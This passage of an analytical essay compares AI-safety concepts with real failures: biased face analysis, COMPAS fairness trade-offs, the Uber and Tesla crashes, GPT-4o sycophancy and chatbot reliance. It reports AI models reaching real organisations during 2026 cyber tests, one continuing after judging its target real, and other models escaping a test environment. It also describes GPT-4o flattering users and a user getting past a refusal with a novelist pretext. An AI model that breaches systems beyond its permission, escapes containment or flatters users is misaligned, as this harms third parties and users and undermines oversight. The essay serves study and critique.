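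The pattern remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were consistent and included many people of both lighter and darker skin. They checked this because some parliaments had better photographs than others, which might have explained the difference. Every mistake that Microsoft's product made on the South African photographs was on a darker-skinned woman.

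The usual explanation is that the companies trained their systems mostly on lighter-skinned faces. This is plausible, but none of the companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest it. Skin colour alone can't be the full explanation, since Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru thought darker skin might correlate with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were less common in the training data.

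If that is right, the case belongs under faulty learning. Amodei and colleagues included failures from "insufficient or poorly curated training data", and distributional shift describes what happens when such a system is used by people unlike those it learned from. They proposed, as an experiment, a speech recogniser that would give reliable estimates of its own confidence on accented speech. A recogniser that works worse for people with a foreign accent gives them worse service, which is discrimination whether or not anybody intended it. This kind of error was also one of the ordinary failures that first drew Amodei to the subject.

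The agenda's second aim, that a system should detect its own poor performance, also applies here. Of the three products, only IBM's reported confidence scores. These were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so they did reflect that these women's faces were harder to classify. But a customer who saw a score of 0.8 would hardly have guessed that the error rate for darker-skinned women was over a third.

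A wrong objective may have played a part as well. If a developer judged a system by its average accuracy on a test set in which 4.4 percent of people are darker-skinned women, IBM's error rate on that group would lower the average by only about 1.5 percentage points. A developer trying to raise the average would have little reason to work on those errors, but might be appalled to learn of them.

The agenda's concepts help to explain a failure like this, but they don't help anyone decide where to look for it. IBM's error rate was 20.3 percent for all women and 22.4 percent for all darker-skinned people. Only someone who examined darker-skinned women as a group would have found their error rate of 34.7 percent. To choose the groups, an auditor needs some idea of who is likely to get worse treatment and why it would matter. Ethics researchers bring this kind of knowledge from outside machine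 learning.

### When definitions of fairness conflict

In both cases so far, the designers could have agreed that something had gone wrong. A hospital that wants to help the sick doesn't want to pass over sicker patients, and a company that sells face analysis wants it to work. The dispute over COMPAS was different, because people disagreed about what it would mean for the software to work correctly.

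American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were only about half as likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same thing for both races, since Black and white defendants who received one reoffended at about the same rate.

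Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their facts right. Northpointe's test, *predictive parity*, requires that among people the tool rates high risk, the same proportion reoffend in each group. ProPublica's test, *error rate balance*, requires that the tool make each type of mistake equally often in each group. Chouldechova proved that if the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool that passes the first test must fail the second.

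The proof rests on an equation that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the proportion of the group who go on to reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the proportion of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rated high risk anyway.

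For example, suppose two groups have 2,000 people each, and half of Group A and a fifth of Group B will reoffend. In both groups the tool misses 30 percent of reoffenders, and 80 percent of the people it rates high risk do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **People who reoffend** | 1,000 | 400 |
| **Reoffenders rated high risk** | 700 | 280 |
| **Other people rated high risk** | 175 | 70 |
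| **People who do not reoffend** | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| **False positive rate** | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The tool correctly rates 700 reoffenders in Group A as high risk. They must make up 80 percent of everyone in the group with that rating, so the tool also rates 175 people high risk who will not reoffend. In Group B, the same reasoning gives 280 reoffenders and 70 people who will not reoffend. But Group A has only 1,000 people who will not reoffend, and Group B has 1,600, so such a person is four times as likely to be rated high risk in Group A as in Group B. Nobody built a preference for Group B into the tool, and race need not be among its inputs.

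The designers can remove the difference only by giving up something else. They could rate more people in Group B as high risk until its false positive rate was also 17.5 percent. If the tool still missed 30 percent of reoffenders, that group would have 280 mistaken high-risk ratings and 280 correct ones. A high-risk rating would then be right half the time in Group B and 80 percent of the time in Group A, so a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret the rating. The designers could instead lower Group A's false positive rate to 4.4 percent and keep high-risk ratings 80 percent reliable in both groups, but then the tool could identify only 175 of Group A's 1,000 reoffenders.

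In the Florida data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that, for the tool to have equal false positive rates and equal predictive values across the two groups, it would have had to miss around 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ. The problem would disappear if a tool made no mistakes or if both groups reoffended at the same rate, but a court can't count on either.

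Judges and legislators could also choose other definitions. Kusner and Loftus describe demographic parity, under which each group would receive high-risk ratings in the same proportion, and individual fairness, under which similar people should receive similar predictions. Chouldechova found demographic parity hard to justify for predictions of crime, though it may suit hiring. Individual fairness requires somebody to say which people are similar, and the parties often disagree about that. In medicine, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* says the choice needs care because patient populations and the consequences of errors vary. A false positive in the hospital's programme gets a patient extra care, while one in a courtroom may lead to a longer sentence.

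COMPAS is hard to describe as an accident, even on the grounds that its designers should have specified error rate balance as their objective. If they had done so and given up predictive parity, Northpointe's test would have shown a bias instead. Some people would have had a legitimate complaint about either tool. The cleaning robot's vase is a poor model for this dispute because everyone in the office would rather keep the vase. Amodei and colleagues were writing about how to get a system to do what its designers want. Their methods could make a tool satisfy whichever criterion a court chose, but could not determine which criterion the court should choose.

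Part of the COMPAS case does fit their definition. The data recorded whether the justice system detected a new offence, and many crimes go unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI clearance rates of 46 percent for violent crimes and 19.4 percent for property crimes. If police caught offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured base rates would be wrong, and recorded reoffending would be a poor stand-in for actual reoffending, much as cost was for illness. Better data might shrink or remove the gap between the groups, but nobody can tell from these data how much of it is real. If the groups' actual reoffending rates differ at all, the criteria still conflict.

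### Systems that do what their owners want

Now suppose a lender trains a model to find the highest interest rate each customer will accept. The model learns to offer worse terms in neighbourhoods with few banks, where most people belong to a minority and have nowhere else to borrow. Profits rise, and the customers are worse off. None of the three sources of failure is present, because the objective was what the lender wanted, the data were good, and the model learned from them well.

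Amodei and colleagues come closest to this case in their discussion of side effects. They wrote that a side effect matters because it may be a negative externality, meaning a harm that falls on somebody else, and that ideally a system would take account of everyone its actions affect. An agent that did this would not overcharge the lender's customers, but the lender would have to want such an agent. The agenda's technical ideas are for designers who want to avoid harming others, and this lender makes money from the harm.

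They listed abuse as a separate problem and gave the example of a criminal who trains a system to break into websites. The lender fits that category less clearly because it is a licensed business with customers. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether its pricing is abuse or ordinary business, and engineers who examined the model would find nothing to repair.

The hospital case shows how close an accident can be to a deliberate choice. The manufacturer checked the finding and helped to correct it. If it had confirmed the bias and kept selling the same product, the harm would no longer have been unexpected, and so would have stopped being an accident, even though the code was the same and the same patients were missing out. The 2016 definition of an accident depends on what the designers intended and expected, whereas discrimination is worse treatment or service for members of a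 group, regardless of intent.

Accidents and discrimination therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other. The agenda's concepts cover discrimination that a system's makers would recognise as a mistake, whether it comes from a bad proxy, missing data or overconfidence on unfamiliar people, and they suggest useful remedies. They do not cover discrimination that the owner accepts or wants, and they cannot resolve a dispute between different but defensible ideas of fairness. A safety researcher could have worked on the hospital's algorithm for years within the 2016 agenda. She would have needed moral and political argument, and probably a change in the law, to decide what Florida's courts owed defendants or to stop the lender.

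## Failures caused by organisations and users as well as by models

The doctors in the hospital study could have overruled the algorithm's advice but mostly didn't. The 2016 agenda doesn't account for their part in the failure, because all three of its sources of accidents lie in a system's objective or its learning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, first written for a workshop in 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that this is a general weakness of the agenda. They matched three of its five problems to real cases and asked what its vocabulary left out.

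Two of the paper's four cases are fatal car crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published long reports on both. The reports support much of the paper's argument, but the paper gets several details wrong.

### Uber's fatal test drive

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a failure of safe exploration, the problem of how a system can learn by trying things without doing serious harm. Uber was developing its software on public roads, so other road users shared the risk.

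According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop the car, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

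The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber's design also prevented the car from braking hard just to reduce the impact if it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The car sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left and hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

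The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, in assessing risk, supervising operators and keeping them attentive, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe are therefore not quite right when they write that the agency declared the "official cause" to be Uber's "inadequate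 safety culture".

The correction does less damage to the argument than one might expect. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Much of the investigation concerned safeguards that Uber had removed, neglected or never set up:

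| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Volvo's automatic braking** | Uber switched it off during tests, to avoid possible radar interference | Uber left it on and changed the frequency of its own radar |
| **A second operator** | Uber had stopped using one about five months earlier | Uber put two people in each car again |
| **A camera facing the operator** | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings | A new system alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away |
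| **Safety staff** | Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager | The division created a separate safety department |

Some of these decisions had sensible reasons. Uber switched to one operator after it fitted a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events. But the remaining operator now had two jobs, and one occasionally required her to look away from the road. A researcher who examined only the driving software would have found the problem with the labels and missed this one.

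### Tesla's Autopilot crash

The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The driver of a Tesla was using Autopilot, a set of features that steer the car and control its speed but require the driver to watch the road. A truck turned left across the highway, and the car hit its side at 74 miles an hour, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) estimates that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

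Raji and Dobbe describe a "bewildered and terrified driver" who was not prepared to act, but the NTSB found no indication that he was aware of the truck. The paper also mentions press reports that the car could not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The NTSB instead explained that Tesla had not designed the system to detect crossing traffic. A federal regulator found no defect in the car, and none of the manufacturers it surveyed had designed their automatic brakes to detect crossing traffic.

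Safe exploration fits this crash awkwardly, because the car was a finished product and wasn't experimenting. Raji and Dobbe include it because Tesla used data from customers' cars to improve later versions, so in their view customers were testing the product in public. Distributional shift, which they don't discuss, seems a better fit. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads such as motorways, but this driver used it on a highway with ordinary junctions. The 2016 agenda called for systems that detect unfamiliar conditions and act cautiously. Autopilot used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road, but Tesla still let drivers turn it on where it was unsuitable.

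The NTSB gave two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods. During 37 minutes of automated driving, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

The agency thought hands on the wheel were a poor measure, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Tesla wanted drivers to pay attention but measured something easier, which is much like the mistake of rewarding a robot for using bleach. The agenda's ideas may therefore explain more of the human side of an accident than Raji and Dobbe allow.

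In both crashes, people relied on automation that still needed watching. People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and they get worse at it as the machines become more reliable. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites evidence of it from aviation, air traffic control and the grounding of a passenger ship. An engineer who halves the number of mistakes a car makes may also make the driver slower to notice the rest. Tests of the software alone could not reveal this effect, which is probably the best evidence in either investigation for studying the person and the machine together.

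### The Netflix Prize and IBM Watson

Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a privacy lawsuit, *Doe v. Netflix*. Netflix had published customers' film ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Researchers showed how to identify some of the customers. Subscribers brought a class action, and Netflix cancelled a further contest.

The agenda describes a side effect as something a designer overlooks. Raji and Dobbe reply that a company may know about the harm and accept it, because the company benefits and the harm falls on other people. American law gives unusually strong protection to records of what people watch, so the Netflix subscribers had grounds to sue. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without that law. They contrast this with screen addiction, where companies face less legal risk and have changed little.

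They also point to harms that occur before anyone uses a system. Developers of face recognition compromise people's privacy by collecting millions of photographs, poorly paid workers label graphic material, and training large models uses a lot of energy.

The Netflix case is a weak test of the 2016 agenda. Netflix exposed its customers by publishing a dataset, not through its recommendation software. Amodei and colleagues had excluded privacy from their subject, and their definition of an accident doesn't cover harm that a company foresees and accepts. The point about power is still good, and it also applies to the lender who profits from overcharging.

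The fourth case is a better match. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool that used IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment. Raji and Dobbe report that privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so Watson's advice drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to help. This is a problem of scalable oversight, since the developers had to rely on a substitute for what they cared about.

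Researchers following the agenda would look for better substitutes. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks may not suit machine learning at all. They compare the cancer tool with a Watson project in genetics, which they describe as the most successful use of Watson at the time. Genetic data is structured and recorded consistently, and the people on the project needed help finding patterns in large amounts of it.

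Their explanation of why MD Anderson's Watson project in Houston ended can't be right. They say that a cancer drug's success in 2018 changed the guidelines for lung cancer, based on a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's predictions, they say, and the programme shut down "as a result". But the article they cite on MD Anderson's break with IBM dates from 2017. The drug may well illustrate a limitation of Watson, but it did not end the project. They also say that no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients, so the project is good evidence of wasted money and poor design but much weaker evidence of harm.

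### Looking at the whole system

Raji and Dobbe draw three conclusions. Safety researchers should study engineering practice, including how people specify, test, install and maintain a system, because a sound design can fail if somebody implements it badly. They should check their list of problems against real cases and revise it as they learn more. They should consider everyone a system affects as well as whether it does what its designers intended, and the people affected should have meaningful ways to object.

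This is a sociotechnical view of safety, which considers a system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. On this view, no one can fully judge whether a model is safe without knowing who will use it, who will supervise those users, and what will happen when it makes a mistake. Even with identical software, Uber's car would have posed a different level of danger to pedestrians with two operators than with one.

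Dobbe has also worked on system safety, an engineering discipline with a similar outlook. Its practitioners assume that parts will fail and people will make mistakes, and they try to design the whole system so that one failure doesn't become a disaster. The NTSB took the same approach to Uber, accepting that experimental software would make misjudgements but faulting the company for having too few layers of protection against them.

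The agency recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a method that it says aviation regulators advocate and other transport industries have adopted. Under such a system, a company decides who is responsible for safety and how, looks for risks and introduces controls, keeps checking that the controls work, and trains its staff. Uber had a control, the camera that faced the operator, but hardly ever checked that it was working.

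A company could do all of this and still decide by itself which harms matter. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson raised this issue in the title of a 2023 article, *AI safety on whose terms?* Herzberg had not volunteered for Uber's experiment. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with an operator inside, so nobody outside Uber had to approve its safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application and have experts evaluate it. That would be a real check on the company, but it would not give the people of Tempe a direct say, which Raji and Dobbe also want.

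People can object only to harm they can see. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) imagines a job applicant whom software rejects for reasons connected with her race or gender. If the software gives no explanation, she has no evidence to support a complaint, and a company could go on calling the software safe. He distinguishes three things that developers might disclose: their code and data, the objectives they gave the system, and the reasons for each decision.

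He mainly criticises the government safety initiatives of late 2023, and he overstates his case when he writes that debates about AI safety hardly mention making AI more visible. Many safety researchers study how models work internally. But an explanation that helps a researcher debug a model may not help a job applicant understand why she didn't get an interview.

### How well the criticism holds up

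Amodei and colleagues might reply that policy was outside their stated scope. It seems unfair to criticise a list of engineering problems for leaving out how test drivers are managed.

That reply works for Netflix but less well for Uber, because Herzberg's death was an accident by the agenda's own definition. Someone who looked only for the agenda's three sources of failure would have an incomplete explanation of it. This would matter less if everyone treated the agenda as covering only part of the field. But Raji and Dobbe chose it partly because researchers cite it so often, and a list that many people use can come to define the field, whether or not that was the intention.

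The evidence is also limited to four cases, which Raji and Dobbe picked because they seemed to fit three problems. They left out reward hacking and distributional shift, and all the cases predate today's chatbots and agents. This sample can't show how often organisations cause AI failures or support the paper's closing claim that the reported causes of such cases are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction".

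They need much less than that for their main argument. One well-documented accident is enough to show that a list of causes is incomplete, and the NTSB had no stake in disputes about AI safety when it investigated Uber. But the agency makes recommendations to companies and governments, so it pays close attention to causes they can change. An investigator who wanted to improve the software might have used the same records to write more about labels and tracking.

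An accident can have a technical cause even when an organisation is also at fault. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This suggests that better software could have saved Herzberg, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because Uber ran the simulation itself and its engineers had already changed the software in response to this crash.

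Several other things might also have prevented Uber's crash in March 2018. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged it with a dummy and an ordinary Volvo of the same model. With its factory automatic braking on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. An accident can have many necessary causes, and it is more useful to ask which one somebody could have fixed most reliably beforehand than which was the real cause. Uber could have turned the Volvo's automatic braking back on or put a second person in the car much sooner than it could have taught its software to recognise every pedestrian.

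The balance might be different for a more capable system. Uber's car could not disable a safeguard or look for a way around it. If a model can, the people who set up the safeguards have to rely more on how the model behaves.

### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, a model has to find hidden information on a simulated network, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped to run the tests.

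The set-up was clearly at fault. The models could not have reached the three organisations from the test machines if those machines had been cut off from the internet, as everyone believed they were. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that neither company had known about the mistake. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying it had found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". Anthropic said that in most cases the models did what the test asked while wrongly believing that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation.

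But the faulty connection doesn't explain why the models behaved differently. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's internal research model stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system. In another incident, a different model continued after concluding that its environment was probably real. In some runs of that test, it wrongly decided that the testers had meant to include the real company. The tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, and the account comes from Anthropic. The research model did roughly what the 2016 agenda had called for from a system in unfamiliar conditions, though only after it had got into the real system.

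Anthropic's models did less to create the opportunity than OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's reached the internet through a connection that people had left open. An ordinary check of that connection would have prevented all three breaches, whatever the models believed. A more cautious model would have been a valuable second layer of protection, because the people running the tests didn't know the connection was open.

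The earliest breach happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test sessions. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Reuters reports that two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Like Uber, Anthropic already had recordings that would have revealed the problem, but nobody had looked at them closely enough.

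## Harm to people who use AI products

Consumer-facing harm is harm to a person through their own ordinary use of an AI product offered to the public. With a chatbot, for example, the person at risk is often the user. The definition excludes the harm to Elaine Herzberg from Uber's car and to the patients whom the hospital's algorithm passed over, because in both cases an organisation ran the software and the people harmed were not using it.

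Harm to people who use AI products differs from discrimination by a decision-maker. When a bank refuses a loan based on a model's recommendation, the applicant neither chose the model nor operated it. The two can coincide, as when a phone's speech recogniser gets its owner's words wrong because of her accent.

Harm to users also differs from harm to third parties. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* describes a proposed class action by women who say that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, produced sexual deepfakes of them. This could have happened to them even if they had never used Grok. Deliberate misuse, in which a user sets out to do harm, often harms third parties, but harm to third parties and harm to users can be hard to separate. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a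 woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. If the allegations are true, the same conversations harmed her and may also have harmed him.

### A refund, a companion and a dangerous question

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

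In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to tell its customer the truth. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

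This is the simplest form of harm to consumers, but it is weak evidence about AI. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it had, so the chatbot may not have used machine learning. Rivers did not think it mattered whether the wrong answer came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. An old legal rule was enough to compensate the customer, and the airline could correct the answer without new research.

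Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, are harder to judge. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general assistants. Some users of Replika, one of these apps, come to feel that it has needs they must meet. Suppose a widower talks to such an app for three hours every evening and gradually stops seeing his friends. He is using it as its makers intended, no single reply is wrong, and he may say he is happier than he has been for years. If the app has left him worse off, the harm is consumer-facing, but somebody would have to show that the app did so and that he would not have withdrawn from his friends anyway.

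Cases where a user talks a model into giving dangerous advice are even harder to classify. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for information about poisoning a person, and it refuses. He then claims to be writing a novel, and it answers. This is misuse if he means to kill his neighbour. If he is thinking of killing himself, he has still bypassed the safeguard on purpose, but he is the person it was meant to protect. American product law generally holds makers responsible for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen, and a company can easily foresee that people in despair will sometimes lie to a chatbot. By that reasoning, the suicidal man's case is consumer-facing harm, although the company can fairly reply that no safeguard stops everyone.

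### How training on approval rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest. An ordinary training method can produce it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a model a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

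A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges an answer right after reading it. Someone who is told that her restaurant plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up that evening and lose her savings a year later, and she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

The weight given to each signal matters as much as what it favours. Suppose a model can give a user either an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal favours the honest answer, while the approval signal favours the flattering one.

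| | Main signal | Approval signal | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest answer** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| **Flattering answer** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

When approval counts for 10 percent of the score, the honest answer scores higher, and training makes it more common. Above about 29 percent, flattery scores higher, even though the main signal has not changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery. This is the kind of misspecified objective that the 2016 agenda described.

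### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

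OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In May it gave a fuller account, which described several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen the model's memory of earlier conversations make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

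Four kinds of check came before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated tests** | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Results generally looked good |
| **Expert testers** | How the model felt to use | Some thought it seemed slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy |
| **Safety tests** | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy |
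| **Trial with a small number of users** | Clicks, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured success partly by the same clicks that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well even if it had not become more useful. It would not have been hard to test for the problem directly. Testers could have shown the model the same flawed business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compared its assessments.

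OpenAI relied on good metrics despite its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even without exact measurements. It also planned to announce even small updates and to let some users volunteer to test new versions early.

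OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish how heavily it weighted each reward signal, so outsiders cannot check which change caused most of the damage. OpenAI also admitted that its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror their users, but that this work had not become part of the launch process. The use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown a great deal in a year, and OpenAI acknowledged that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

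### Four weeks with a chatbot

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the most careful experiment on reliance described here. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Within each of these groups, they discussed whatever they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one.

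The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, time with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. They also measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, with a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each. Every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

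Fang and colleagues found larger associations with how long people chatted. Those who spent more time each day with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), less sociable (−0.05), more dependent (0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04), even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But people chose how long to chat, and someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was lonely. The random assignment doesn't help rule this out, and they present the finding as a correlation.

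Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text. With daily time held constant, people who used the neutral voice were less lonely (−0.04) and less dependent (−0.07) than those who used text, as were people who used the engaging voice (−0.03 and −0.11). These effects are small. For comparison, the standard deviation of participants' loneliness at the start was 0.77. Holding time constant also complicates the comparison between voice and text, because voice led people to talk longer, 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice against 4.35 with text.

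The direction of the result still matters because many people would expect the more humanlike product to make its users more dependent. Text conversations contained more emotion and personal disclosure than spoken ones. Impersonal topics were not clearly safer either. Participants with personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than those who could discuss anything, and among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Simply making a chatbot colder might not help users, since with longer daily use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

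The study provides little evidence about the people critics worry about most. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, and more than 70 percent had never tried a companion chatbot. Those who had used one before showed more dependence at the end (0.12). A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over 3 million conversations by machine and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so an average across all users can look harmless even when a few are in serious trouble.

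### From a small rate to a million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of weekly users whose messages showed signs of such trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the shares by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. The last column below gives the proportion of replies from the previous and new versions of GPT-5 that met OpenAI's guidelines in its automated tests.

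| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Replies within guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| **Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| **Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

One person can appear in more than one row. Even so, 0.15 percent of 800 million is 1.2 million people, and any flaw in how the model answers them would recur on that scale every week.

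OpenAI's figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people in any population are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it, perhaps because it is available at any hour. To estimate an effect, researchers would need a comparison that the figures don't include, such as one between similar people with and without access, or between the same users before and after a change to the model.

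They may also be a poor count of the people in distress. OpenAI warns that searching for something very rare produces false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags only 0.07 percent of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent of users. Nearly half of them are not planning suicide, and the detector misses 200 people who are.

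Whether or not ChatGPT makes people suicidal, its replies may harm someone who was already suicidal when he opened it. OpenAI tests the replies for this reason. Its tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, to the standard safety tests for every new model.

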